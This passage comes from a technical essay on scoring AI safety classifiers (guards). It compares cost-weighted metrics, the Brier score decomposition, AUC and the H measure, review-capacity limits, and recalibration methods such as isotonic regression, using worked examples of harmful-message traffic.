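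Flores and colleagues replied by restricting the weights to thresholds from 5% to 20%, which gave nearly the same ranking as net benefit at 5%. The exception was the policy of treating everyone. It beats the specific test at 5%, but its net benefit falls to zero at 20%, and the interval score takes both ends into account. Assel and colleagues had already written that they were not arguing against the Brier score in general and had not examined versions that penalize the two errors differently. The remaining dispute is mostly practical. Net benefit at one threshold is simpler to explain, but an interval score is more useful when people can't agree on the threshold.

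### Asking people for a cost ratio

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose asking a doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, and how much they would regret giving one that turned out to be unnecessary. The first rating divided by the second is the cost ratio. In their examples, ratings of 60 and 30 give a ratio of 2 and a threshold of 33%, while ratings of 50 and 10 give a ratio of 5 and a threshold of about 17%.

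These scales would work badly for severe harms. With whole-number answers, the highest ratio anyone can express is 100 to 1, and changing the second answer from 1 to 2 halves that ratio.

Zhu and colleagues adapt the idea to get a distribution of thresholds. An analyst explains the cost-threshold rule to a group of doctors, then shows them the main characteristics and estimated risks of realistic patients and asks whether they would treat each one. The distribution consists of the risks at which the doctors switch from not treating to treating.

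A trust-and-safety team could do the same with batches of messages. The analyst might describe 1,000 similar requests, say that 5 come from people who will misuse the answer, and ask whether to block them all, then repeat the question with 2 or 20. Someone who blocks the batch with 5 but not the batch with 2 has a threshold between 0.002 and 0.005, which corresponds to a ratio between 199 and 499. Counts are probably easier to judge than a probability of 0.005, and the questions can cover ratios outside the range of the regret scales. The panel should include people who handle complaints about wrongly blocked messages, since staff who investigate incidents mostly see the misses. The analyst should ask about each kind of harm separately.

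An operator's existing policy also gives evidence of how it weighs misses against false alarms. In the example traffic, the middle group has 32 harmless messages for each harmful one, so an operator that flags this group behaves as if a miss costs more than 32 false alarms. The bottom group has 999 harmless messages for each harmful one, so an operator that lets it through behaves as if a miss costs less than 999 false alarms. These limits show only what the operator does now, which may be a mistake, but a panel whose answers fall far outside them should explain the difference.

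### Harms that differ by orders of magnitude

A missed insult and a missed request for help with a weapon need different weights. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Zhu and colleagues describe cancer surgery that may be worthwhile for a young patient when the risk of progression is above 10%, but for an old patient only when it is above 20%, so a young and an old patient who both have a 15% risk should get different treatment.

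A guard can handle this if it gives a separate probability for each category of harm. Suppose a message belongs to at most one harmful category, has probability pⱼ of belonging to category j, and costs kⱼ false alarms if it does and the guard passes it. Flagging has an expected cost equal to the probability that the message is harmless, 1 − Σpⱼ. Passing has an expected cost of Σkⱼpⱼ. Since each category's threshold is cⱼ = 1/(1 + kⱼ), flagging is cheaper when

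Σ pⱼ/cⱼ > 1.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 for insults and 0.001 for weapons, and a message has a 4% chance of being an insult and a 0.07% chance of being a weapons request. Dividing each probability by its threshold and adding the results gives 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. This is above 1, so the operator should flag the message, although neither probability reaches its own threshold. The operator can't calculate this score if the guard reports only the total probability, 4.07%.

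An evaluator can score each category over its own range of thresholds, but should express the losses in units of one false alarm before adding the scores. Otherwise a missed weapons request counts as 0.999 and a missed insult as 0.9, which removes most of the difference the categories were meant to capture.

Harm also varies within a category, so the operator needs a forecast of expected harm as well as a probability. If harm is measured in false alarms, the operator should flag a message when the expected harm of passing it exceeds the probability that it is harmless. Suppose 3% of a group's messages are harmful. If those messages have an average harm of 10, the expected harm per message is 0.3, which is below 0.97, so the operator should pass the group. If their average harm is 300, the expected harm is 9, and the operator should flag it. Multiplying the penalty on each harmful message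 by its severity would not produce this forecast, because weights that depend on the outcome distort the probability. A separate forecast of harm avoids this distortion and can be scored by its squared difference from the actual harm, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the true mean. Murphy's identity still holds with each group's average harm per message in place of r. But someone has to put a number on the harm of every labelled message, and a few extreme cases will dominate the score.

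For the worst harms, a team may name a ratio of a million, which puts the threshold at one in a million. On the example traffic, any ratio above 999 means flagging everything, which makes the guard useless. A company that would never accept flagging everything does not really hold that ratio for all its traffic. It may hold it for one topic, and Anthropic's early biology safeguards, which diverted almost every biology question, are at least consistent with a very high ratio. Scoring a classifier at such thresholds is also a problem, because no realistic test set can show whether a group's harmful share is above or below one in a million. It seems more sensible to end the range of thresholds at the lowest rate that can be checked with the labelled data, and to decide by policy which topics to block outright.

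### When capacity sets the threshold

A cost ratio assumes that the operator can decide on each message separately. That fails when human reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages, K. Flores and colleagues work out what happens to the cost. If the dataset has P harmful messages and reviewers find T of them among the K they read, there are K − T false alarms and P − T misses. The cost is

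c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T.

Only T depends on the classifier. The cost ratio no longer affects which classifier is best, and neither does calibration, because reviewers read the K messages with the highest scores.

Suppose reviewers can read 500 of the 10,000 messages in the example traffic. Using A's ranking, they read the top group and 400 messages from the middle group, and find 76 harmful messages on average. They find the same number with B, C and D, which rank the groups in the same order. They find 65.5 with E and 45.5 with F, although F's cost is half of E's when the operator acts on a cost ratio of 99. If they can read 1,000 messages, they find more with F (91) than with E (67).

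A fixed review capacity implies a cost ratio that depends on the traffic. With 500 reviews, the last messages the reviewers read come from the middle group, as if a miss were as bad as about 32 false alarms. If an attack adds 500 messages to the top group, the reviewers never reach the middle group, and a message they would have read the day before goes through. A hard daily limit on false alarms also makes the decision on one message depend on the day's other messages. A limit on the average over several months has much less of this effect, because the operator can meet it with a steady threshold and occasional adjustments.

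Flores and colleagues recommend counting the harmful messages among the top K when review capacity is known, and using the AUC when it is unknown or changing. Many operators will need two evaluations: a weighted score for automatic blocking and, for the review queue, a count of the harmful messages found.

### Which metrics can match a decision

In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) ask more generally which metrics can rank classifiers by usefulness. They call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decisions if there are non-negative weights on those decisions for which the metric always ranks classifiers the same way as the weighted average utility, including ties, whatever the labels are.

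For flag-or-pass decisions, the Brier score, the logarithmic score and accuracy all qualify, with the weights described earlier. Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights pathological. That is harsh for the Brier score, whose weights are a poor match for most operators. The word fits accuracy better, because accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. Accuracy is still popular. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that, at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers used accuracy.

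No weighting of operators can reproduce the ECE's rankings. When decisions are independent, the total cost is a sum over messages, so the effect of changing one message's score on that cost cannot depend on the other messages' scores, but its effect on the ECE can. For example, a bin from 0.4 to 0.6 might contain two messages, one of them harmful, with the first message's score rising from 0.45 to 0.55. If the second message has a score of 0.55, the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.05. If the second has a score of 0.45, the average rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and the ECE falls from 0.05 to 0. The operator's cost changes by the same amount in both cases. An evaluator can still use the ECE to look for miscalibration, but a lower ECE does not guarantee a lower cost for any operator.

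The Brier score also fails when reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages, K. If none of the messages is harmful, reviewers will find nothing whichever classifier chooses the K messages, so all classifiers are equally useful. Yet a classifier that scores every message 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.0625, while one that scores every message 0.75 has a Brier score of 0.5625. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the seven classification metrics they examined is aligned with this kind of selection. They propose measuring the share of harmful cases among the K highest-scored cases and averaging it over plausible values of K.

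The researchers' own metrics, which average utility over plausible decisions, did best in tests on standard datasets, but in those tests the metrics and the decisions had the same form. A harder test used the profits of a wind farm that has to bid a day ahead to sell its electricity. The researchers measured how well each metric's ranking of models matched the ranking by profit, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median was 0.16 for their metrics and −0.24 for the ECE. Even 0.16 is a weak match, and their metrics scored below zero in some runs. In two further case studies, on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending, their metrics matched the financial results more reliably, even though some actual costs were far from the assumed ones.

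## Where resolution differs from detection ability

Evaluators often read the resolution term as a measure of detection ability, and Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to AUC. Relabeling the scores without changing their order affects neither measure, so classifiers A, B, C and D all have an AUC of 0.937 and a Brier resolution of 0.00408. But the two measures give opposite rankings for E and F. E cannot separate the bottom two groups of the example traffic, and F cannot separate the top two. F has the higher AUC (0.909 against 0.818), while E has more than five times as much Brier resolution (0.00401 against 0.00073).

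### Why AUC and resolution disagree

AUC compares a random harmful message with a random harmless one. Brier resolution also has a meaning for such pairs once an evaluator divides it by the uncertainty term. The average harmful share r is E(r²)/π over the groups that harmful messages fall into, and [π − E(r²)]/(1 − π) over the groups that harmless messages fall into. The difference between the two is

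[E(r²) − π²] / [π(1 − π)] = resolution / uncertainty.

AUC therefore measures how often a harmful message ranks above a harmless one, while normalized resolution measures the average difference in risk between their groups. F places 91 of the 100 harmful messages in its upper group, so it ranks most pairs correctly. But only 9.1% of that group is harmful, and the average difference in risk is 0.074. E places only 64 harmful messages in its upper group, but 64% of that group is harmful, and the average difference is 0.405. A classifier can score well on resolution by finding a group with very high risk, even if it misses many harmful messages.

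F has a lower cost than E only at cost ratios above about 32, so neither ranking suits every operator. AUC orders the two correctly for an operator with a ratio of 99 but not for one with a ratio of 10.

The disagreement is possible only because the two classifiers' ROC curves cross. An ROC curve plots the share of harmful messages caught against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold moves, and AUC is the area under it. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated classifiers cross as many times as their Murphy curves, which plot loss against the cost threshold. If the ROC curves never cross, the classifier with the higher AUC also has at least as much resolution under every set of weights. But ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison on ten data sets in which one classifier dominated the rest on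 only one data set.

### Dividing by uncertainty

Raw resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, which is 0.0099 when 1% of messages are harmful and 0.25 when half are. A resolution of 0.05 would be impossible on the example traffic but mediocre on a balanced test set, so raw values from the two are not comparable.

Normalized resolution removes this ceiling, because a perfect classifier gets 1 at any prevalence. Zhu and colleagues describe a related measure, the scaled Brier score, which also subtracts miscalibration:

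(resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty.

The skill score is 0.41 for classifier A and 0.31 for classifier C. It can fall below zero for a badly miscalibrated classifier, although its range is given as 0 to 100%. Classifier D, which outputs inflated scores, has a skill score of −5.2.

Resolution divided by uncertainty still depends on prevalence. Suppose an evaluator builds a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, drawing each kind at random from the example traffic. Each kind is still split among the score groups in the same proportions, and the AUC stays the same. But each group now has far fewer harmless messages for each harmful one, so a larger share of its messages is harmful. In F's upper group, that share rises from 9.1% to 91%.

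| Measure | A | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, at either prevalence | 0.937 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| Normalized Brier resolution, 1% harmful | 0.412 | 0.405 | 0.074 |
| Normalized Brier resolution, 50% harmful | 0.696 | 0.464 | 0.669 |
| H measure, Beta(2, 2) weights, 1% harmful | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.014 |
| H measure, Beta(2, 100) weights, 1% harmful | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.696 |

On the balanced test set, A's normalized resolution rises from 0.41 to 0.70 and F overtakes E, although none of the classifiers has changed. Normalized resolution measures detection on a particular mix of messages. It also does not account for how difficult the messages are, so a value of 0.4 may be poor on obvious threats and close to the best possible on ambiguous chemistry questions.

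### Hand's objection to AUC

The last two rows of the table show the H measure, which Hand proposed as a replacement for AUC. His objection to AUC concerns the cost ratios hidden inside it. Suppose every operator sets the cheapest threshold for its own costs, which gives a loss of L(c) at cost threshold c. Hand shows that AUC is then an average of these losses in disguise:

average L(c) = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

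The average is over values of c that come from the classifier's own recalibrated scores. For E, 99% of messages have a recalibrated score of 0.0036, so 99% of the weight falls on a cost ratio of 274. For F, 90% of the weight falls on a ratio of 999 and 10% on a ratio of 10. The average losses are 0.0036 for E and 0.0018 for F, which the formula converts back to AUCs of 0.818 and 0.909. An evaluator who compares the two AUCs is in effect assuming that the number of false alarms a miss is worth depends on which classifier the operator uses.

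Hand calls this "fundamentally incoherent", since the harm of a miss depends on the problem and not on the tool. His H measure uses the same weights w(c) for every classifier:

H = 1 − (average loss with the best thresholds) / (average loss of a classifier with no detection ability).

The denominator is the weighted uncertainty term. Zhu and colleagues show that H equals the scaled weighted Brier score when a classifier is calibrated. The miscalibration term is then zero, so H is weighted resolution divided by weighted uncertainty. With equal weights, H is the normalized Brier resolution in the table.

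The two measures differ for a miscalibrated classifier, because H is calculated as if the operator finds the best threshold whatever the scores are. A, B, C and D therefore have the same H. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*, argue that the loss behind H is strictly proper, and their proof applies the cost threshold directly to the stated probability. Used that way, the loss rewards calibration, but H in its original form does not, because the threshold is chosen after the scores are known.

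How suitable H is depends on its weights. Hand recommended that researchers always report H with Beta(2, 2) weights, alongside any version with their own, so that results are comparable. The Beta(2, 2) weights centre on equal costs and give F an H of 0.014, which makes it look almost worthless. Beta(2, 100) weights, which peak at a cost ratio of 99, give F an H of 0.696 and put it ahead of E.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos have since replaced the default with a Beta distribution that peaks at the prevalence, because they argue that missing a member of a rare class, such as a fraudulent payment, is usually worse than a false alarm. On the example traffic, the new default peaks at a threshold of 0.01, as a safety operator might want. But the distribution is so wide that about 83% of its weight still falls on cost ratios below 10. F's H is only about 0.1, compared with almost 0.5 for E, so a safety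 team should choose its own weights.

### The reply: it depends on how operators set thresholds

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on his assumption that operators always find the cheapest threshold. They consider this too optimistic, because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one on new data. They suppose instead that the operator uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, while every cost threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expected loss, on a scale where a false alarm costs 2c and a miss 2(1 − c), is then

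2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2.

This loss falls steadily as AUC rises, and the cost weights no longer depend on the classifier. AUC is therefore a coherent measure of loss for someone who sets thresholds this way.

A companion paper, *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011), extends the argument to other ways of setting a threshold and shows that each has its own matching metric. It compares two models on one data set, with all cost thresholds equally likely. The naive Bayes model has the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but the decision tree has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33).

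| How the operator sets the threshold | Matching metric | Loss of naive Bayes | Loss of decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | Accuracy | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the cost threshold, trusting the scores | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of cases that rises with the cost of a miss | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the cheapest point for each cost ratio | Refinement loss | 0.095 | 0.209 |

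Naive Bayes ranks examples well but estimates their probabilities poorly, so whether it is the better model depends on how the operator will set the threshold. It is the better choice if the operator uses only the order of the scores, but the worse one if the operator trusts them as probabilities.

The argument is sound, but AUC measures cost only for operators who choose thresholds in ways a safety team would not. Under the third method, an operator flags a share of messages equal to the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the two costs, so an operator with a cost ratio of 99 would flag 99% of its traffic. With random thresholds, even a perfect classifier would flag about half of all messages and have an expected loss of 0.49 on the example traffic, compared with 0.01 for passing every message.

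Hand and Anagnostopoulos also argue that giving every rank the same chance of being the threshold is a strong assumption. In disease screening, for example, nobody would want to flag 90% of a population for a condition that affects one person in two million. They accept AUC as a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, and Flach and colleagues consider its meaning as a ranking measure beyond dispute. The two groups disagree about whether AUC also measures the cost of decisions. Weighted resolution suits an operator who can name a range of costs and act on calibrated scores better than AUC does, but AUC remains useful for a review queue of unknown length.

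### When higher scores mean lower risk

Both resolution and AUC become harder to interpret if the harmful share does not rise steadily with the score. Suppose classifier G forms the same groups as A but gives a score of 0.02 to the group that is 64% harmful and 0.5 to the group that is 3% harmful. This could happen if attackers disguise dangerous requests and the classifier scores innocent requests too high when they contain alarming words. G has the same Brier resolution as A, because resolution does not depend on the order of the groups, but its AUC is 0.881, compared with 0.937 for A.

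An operator with a cost ratio of 10 would like to flag only the 64% group, at a total cost of 396. No threshold on G can do this, because any threshold low enough to flag that group also flags the 900 messages scored 0.5. With a threshold, the operator's best option is to flag both groups, at a cost of 999. The operator can reach 396 only by recalibrating each score separately, which reverses the order of the two groups.

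Hand deals with such cases by replacing the ROC curve with its convex hull, the tightest curve without dents that lies on or above it. The hull leaves out thresholds inside a dent because they don't give the lowest cost at any cost ratio. For G, this merges the upper two groups and lowers resolution from 0.00408 to 0.00073, the same as F's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that refinement loss, calculated on the groups that remain, equals the average loss of operators who set the best threshold for each cost ratio, with all cost thresholds weighted equally. The lower figure therefore measures G's value to someone who can only move a threshold.

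Isotonic regression, which fits a calibration curve that cannot fall as the score rises, merges the same groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues use it for their decomposition, so they would also report 0.00073. It is a sensible default when a dip in the curve may be due to chance, because counting chance dips would inflate resolution. But if the dip is real, the method hides information in the scores. An evaluator who suspects a real dip should calculate resolution with and without merging and read the messages in the dip, because 0.00335 of G's resolution depends on them.

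### Rounded and saturated scores

Isotonic regression merges groups only in the analysis, so the original scores survive, but a guard's own software can merge groups permanently. If it rounds A's scores of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.64 to one decimal place, they become 0.0, 0.0 and 0.6. The bottom two groups then share a score, as they do in E, and no recalibration of the rounded scores can separate them. About 70% of the resulting increase in the Brier score appears in the resolution term, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the company needs a better model, when the fault lies in how the software reports scores.

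Guards that reason before answering can lose information in a similar way. Na compared ResponseGuard, which scores a response with a small output layer, with a guard that writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. In the reasoning guard's output, 99.8% of the verdict-token probabilities were at 0 or 1. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches.

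The loss is so large because F gives the same score to every message in its upper group, which contains 91 harmful and 909 harmless messages. A 1% limit allows only 99 false alarms, so the operator can't flag the whole group, and no threshold can divide it. Picking messages from the group at random up to the limit would catch about 10 harmful messages, or 11% of the 91. With A's scores, the operator could flag the 64% group first and catch about 66. F's AUC of 0.909 gives little indication that it would catch so few harmful messages at this limit.

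Rounding may cause part of the saturation. Na ran the guards in bfloat16, which rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1. Recomputing the scores from logits stored at higher precision would restore the differences lost to rounding. The reasoning may also settle the verdict before the guard reaches the answer token. When Na generated the reasoning several times for the same input, the verdict on text changed in only 2.5% of comparisons, so averaging over runs would probably produce few intermediate scores.

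The guard's internal state seems to hold more information than its score. Na fitted a one-dimensional classifier to that state when the guard gives its verdict, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 on text and 0.75 on images. Reading a score from the internal state might therefore recover some of the gradations that the verdict token loses. ResponseGuard works roughly this way, and its scores spread across the whole range. Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so the scores of other reasoning guards may saturate less.

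### Grouping loss

Saturation causes an extreme form of grouping loss, Kull and Flach's term for what a classifier loses by giving the same score to messages with different true risks. Let q be a message's true risk given everything the guard can see, and r, as before, the harmful share among messages with the same score. The Brier score then has three parts that cannot be negative:

Brier = E(p − r)² + E(r − q)² + E[q(1 − q)].

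These are miscalibration, grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which even the best possible model would have. The last two add up to refinement loss, so

resolution = uncertainty − irreducible loss − grouping loss.

Resolution therefore measures the information about risk in the score, which may be less than the model could detect or the message contains. If A's rates are the true risks, the grouping loss is zero for A, 0.00007 for E and 0.00335 for F. In the ten-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, the grouping loss of 0.07 comes entirely from six cases that share one score. The true probabilities of the three classes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for two of these cases, and 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the other four.

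A classifier can be calibrated and still misstate the risk of individual cases. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes one that gives every case a score of either 0.2 or 0.7. It is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet no case's true risk equals its score. Its accuracy is optimal only because each score lies on the same side of the decision threshold as the true risk. A different cost ratio would move the threshold and could leave some scores on the wrong side of it. According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), the grouping loss is the gap between the information available and the information that the score uses. A score that ranks cases in exactly the same order as their true risks has no such gap.

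Nobody can observe the true risk of a single message, but an evaluator can look for differences among messages with the same score. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) does this for language models' confidence in their answers. It divides answers with the same confidence into subgroups and uses the spread of the subgroups' error rates to calculate a lower bound on the grouping loss. An ordinary calibration curve can look perfect even when every subgroup is miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

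The same check could save a safety operator money. Suppose half of the 900 messages in A's middle group are in English, and 3 of those are harmful, compared with 24 of the other 450. The whole group is still 3% harmful, so A remains calibrated. But the English messages have a harmful rate of 0.7%, below the cost threshold of 0.01, while the others have a rate of 5.3%. If an operator with a cost ratio of 99 passes the English messages, it avoids 447 false alarms and accepts 3 more misses, which count as 297 false alarms. The operator saves the equivalent of 150 false alarms, and could not have found this saving from A's resolution or AUC.

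## Estimating the terms when harmful cases are rare

The true harmful shares are known for the example traffic, but a real evaluator has to estimate each share r from only the scores and a sample of labelled messages. Most guards give nearly every message a different score, so the evaluator must first decide which scores to group together. That choice can move a loss from the miscalibration term to the resolution term, or make it disappear.

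### What bins hide

The usual method sorts scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its observed share of harmful messages. Ten bins of equal width put the scores 0.001 and 0.03 together, so classifier A looks like E, which can't separate the bottom two groups. Ten bins of equal size hold 1,000 messages each, so the top group shares a bin with the middle group. A then looks like F and appears to have lost 82% of its resolution.

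The effect on B is worse. B scores the middle group 0.005 instead of 0.03. For an operator with a cost ratio of 99, this miscalibration causes a loss equivalent to 1,800 false alarms. In the lowest equal-width bin, B's average score is 0.0014 and the harmful share is 0.0036. Both are below the cost threshold of 0.01, so the measured miscalibration is zero and the entire loss appears as lost resolution. The evaluator would conclude that the company needs a better guard, although B only needs recalibrating.

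The three terms also stop adding up to the Brier score, because they are computed as if the classifier gave every message its bin's average score. With equal-size bins, A's terms add up to 0.00917 instead of 0.00582. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derive the missing part, which is the variance of the scores inside each bin minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In their test on 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, the sum of the three terms exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

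Stephenson and colleagues add the missing part to resolution. Siegert points out that taking differences between scores adds it to miscalibration instead. With equal-size bins, the second method recovers B's full miscalibration of 1,800, because B scores 3,600 and its recalibrated version scores 1,800. It doesn't help with equal-width bins, where the recalibrated version also scores 3,600.

Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer messages, and with one message per bin the miscalibration term equals the Brier score. Even a small change in the number of bins can change the results a lot. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for one set of rain forecasts in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three looked drastically different. In their later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the choice of bins lets an analyst "fudge results", on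 purpose or not.

### How sampling noise inflates the terms

Suppose a bin contains n labelled messages and has a true harmful rate of r. The observed share, r̂, varies around r from sample to sample with variance r(1 − r)/n. Over many samples,

average of (p − r̂)² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)/n.

The last term is noise, but it counts as miscalibration. In a sample of N messages, a bin of n messages has weight n/N, so n cancels and each bin inflates the miscalibration term by r(1 − r)/N, regardless of the bin's size. The total inflation therefore grows with the number of bins.

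For A's three groups, the inflation is

(0.001 × 0.999 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.64 × 0.36)/N = 0.26/N.

A is perfectly calibrated, but its measured miscalibration averages 0.000026 with 10,000 labelled messages, almost half of B's true miscalibration of 0.000056. With 1,000 labelled messages, it averages 0.00026, more than four times B's true miscalibration.

The same noise inflates resolution, because it spreads the observed shares further from the prevalence. But the estimated prevalence is also noisy, which lowers both resolution and uncertainty by π(1 − π)/N on average. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, conclude that the standard method overestimates miscalibration, underestimates uncertainty, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. It overestimates resolution by 0.25/N for A, but underestimates it for a perfect classifier, because every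 bin is entirely harmful or entirely harmless and only the prevalence is noisy.

Their correction subtracts an estimate of the noise:

corrected miscalibration = measured miscalibration − (1/N) × sum over bins of r̂(1 − r̂) × n/(n − 1).

The evaluator subtracts the same sum from resolution, then adds π̂(1 − π̂)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, where π̂ is the observed prevalence. The Brier score doesn't change.

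*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts each. The true miscalibration was 0.034. On average, the standard estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected estimate was 0.0012 too low. The estimates typically varied by about 0.012 between samples, which is much larger than the average error that the correction reduced.

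Ferro and Fricker prove that no correction can remove the bias completely. For example, the noise in a bin can't be estimated from a single message, so the formula skips bins with only one. The corrected terms can also be negative. If a sample of 10,000 happened to match the example traffic exactly, A's measured miscalibration would be zero and its corrected value would be −0.000026. Siegert suggests moving all three terms towards their corrected values only until one reaches the limit of its possible range.

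The ECE has a similar bias, but the formula above doesn't correct it, because the ECE uses absolute rather than squared gaps. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives an example in which the true gap at one score is 0.010 but the measured gap averages 0.025, because taking absolute values makes negative estimates positive. The bias is larger in smaller samples, so a guard could look worse calibrated in one language than in another merely because the evaluator has fewer labelled messages in the first. The paper's most effective correction shrinks all the measured gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus noise would produce the observed average.

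Estimates of cost at a single threshold are also biased upwards. Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 messages, of which 90 are in A's middle group. There is a 6% chance that none of the 90 is harmful. The group's observed rate would then be zero, below the threshold of 0.01, and A would appear to raise 900 needless false alarms per 10,000 messages by flagging the group. To find out how much of the measured miscalibration could be due to chance, the evaluator can repeatedly generate artificial labels from the classifier's scores, as if the scores were perfectly calibrated, and recompute the term each time.

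### Pooling messages instead of choosing bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues base their decomposition, called CORP, on isotonic regression, which lets the data determine the bins. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best-fitting rates that never fall as the score rises:

1. Sort the messages by score and give each one a rate of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Messages with the same score start as one group.
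2. Wherever a group has a higher rate than the next group up, merge the two and use their combined rate.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall.

The table shows the result for eight messages, three of them harmful.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

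The third message is harmful and the fourth is not, so they merge at a rate of 1/2. The fifth has a rate of 0, which is lower, so it joins them and the rate becomes 1/3. The sixth and seventh merge at 1/2. The rates now rise from left to right, so the algorithm stops.

The terms are then differences between average Brier scores, as in Siegert's version of the decomposition. The Brier score is 0.2368 for the original scores, 0.1458 for the recalibrated ones and 0.2344 for a constant score of 3/8. Miscalibration is therefore 0.0909, resolution 0.0885 and uncertainty 0.2344.

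To compute a threshold-weighted score, the evaluator can reuse the recalibrated scores without refitting them. Suppose a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. An operator using the original scores passes the first three messages and flags the rest, which gives one miss and three false alarms, for a cost of 102. With the recalibrated scores, the operator also flags the third message, which removes the miss and lowers the cost to 3. With the constant score, the operator flags everything, for a cost of 5. Miscalibration is therefore 102 − 3 = 99, resolution is 5 − 3 = 2, and uncertainty is 5. For a range of thresholds, the evaluator averages the costs using the chosen weights.

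*The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) shows that, among all recalibrations that keep the scores in order, the algorithm's output is best under every regular proper score. One set of recalibrated scores is therefore enough, and CORP's miscalibration and resolution terms are never negative. The terms also add up exactly, and two evaluators with the same data get the same answer. If the observed rates already rise with the score, as they do for A, B and C, CORP gives Murphy's original terms.

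These guarantees apply only to the data used for the fit, as *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) points out. In the example, the miscalibration of 99 comes from one harmful message with a low score, so we would not expect recalibration to improve results that much on new messages. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that decomposing a sample's score generally overstates what recalibration could achieve.

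Overfitting is worst at the ends of the score range. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurance pricing, recommends merging the bins at each end for this reason. With a guard, every message that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful message gets an estimated harm rate of exactly zero, which is a poor estimate for an operator who cares about risks of one in a thousand.

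In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP did better at every sample size than the binning methods they compared it with. But the simulated forecasts were calibrated, so their true rates rose with the score, unlike classifier G's. With continuous scores, the error in the estimated rates shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many when there are only a few distinct scores.

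Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line instead of isotonic regression, which tends to overfit and whose large-sample behaviour is unclear for tests on the terms. A line has only two parameters, which lets them test whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in resolution. They found that professional forecasters of US inflation had significantly better resolution than consumers, although the difference in total score was usually not significant. A similar test would be useful for comparing guards on a few dozen harmful messages. But a line can't reproduce an error like B's, which affects only the middle of the range, so the test could miss most of it.

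### Recalibration and lost resolution

Recalibrating scores by binning also loses resolution. In a study of image classifiers, Resin showed this loss on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Resin scored each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each class makes up 1% of the images, so the uncertainty term is 0.0099, the same as for the example traffic.

| Recalibration method | Miscalibration (×100) | Resolution (×100) | Brier score (×100) | Accuracy |
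|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 0.775 |
| Histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 0.483 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.770 |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.035 | 0.702 | 0.323 | 0.773 |

Histogram binning removed more than 90% of the miscalibration and 82% of the resolution, averaged over seven classifiers with each class recalibrated separately. F also loses 82% of A's resolution when the top group is merged into a larger bin. Something similar probably happened with the seven classifiers, since a wide bin mixes the few images of a rare class with many others.

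Ordinary isotonic regression also lost some resolution, because it gives every image in a block the same score. The smoothed version draws straight lines between the middles of the blocks, so images keep different scores. This kept all the resolution but removed only about a tenth of the miscalibration. The best Brier score, 0.320, came from smoothing and then rescaling each image's probabilities to add up to one. A guard that outputs a single probability doesn't need the rescaling.

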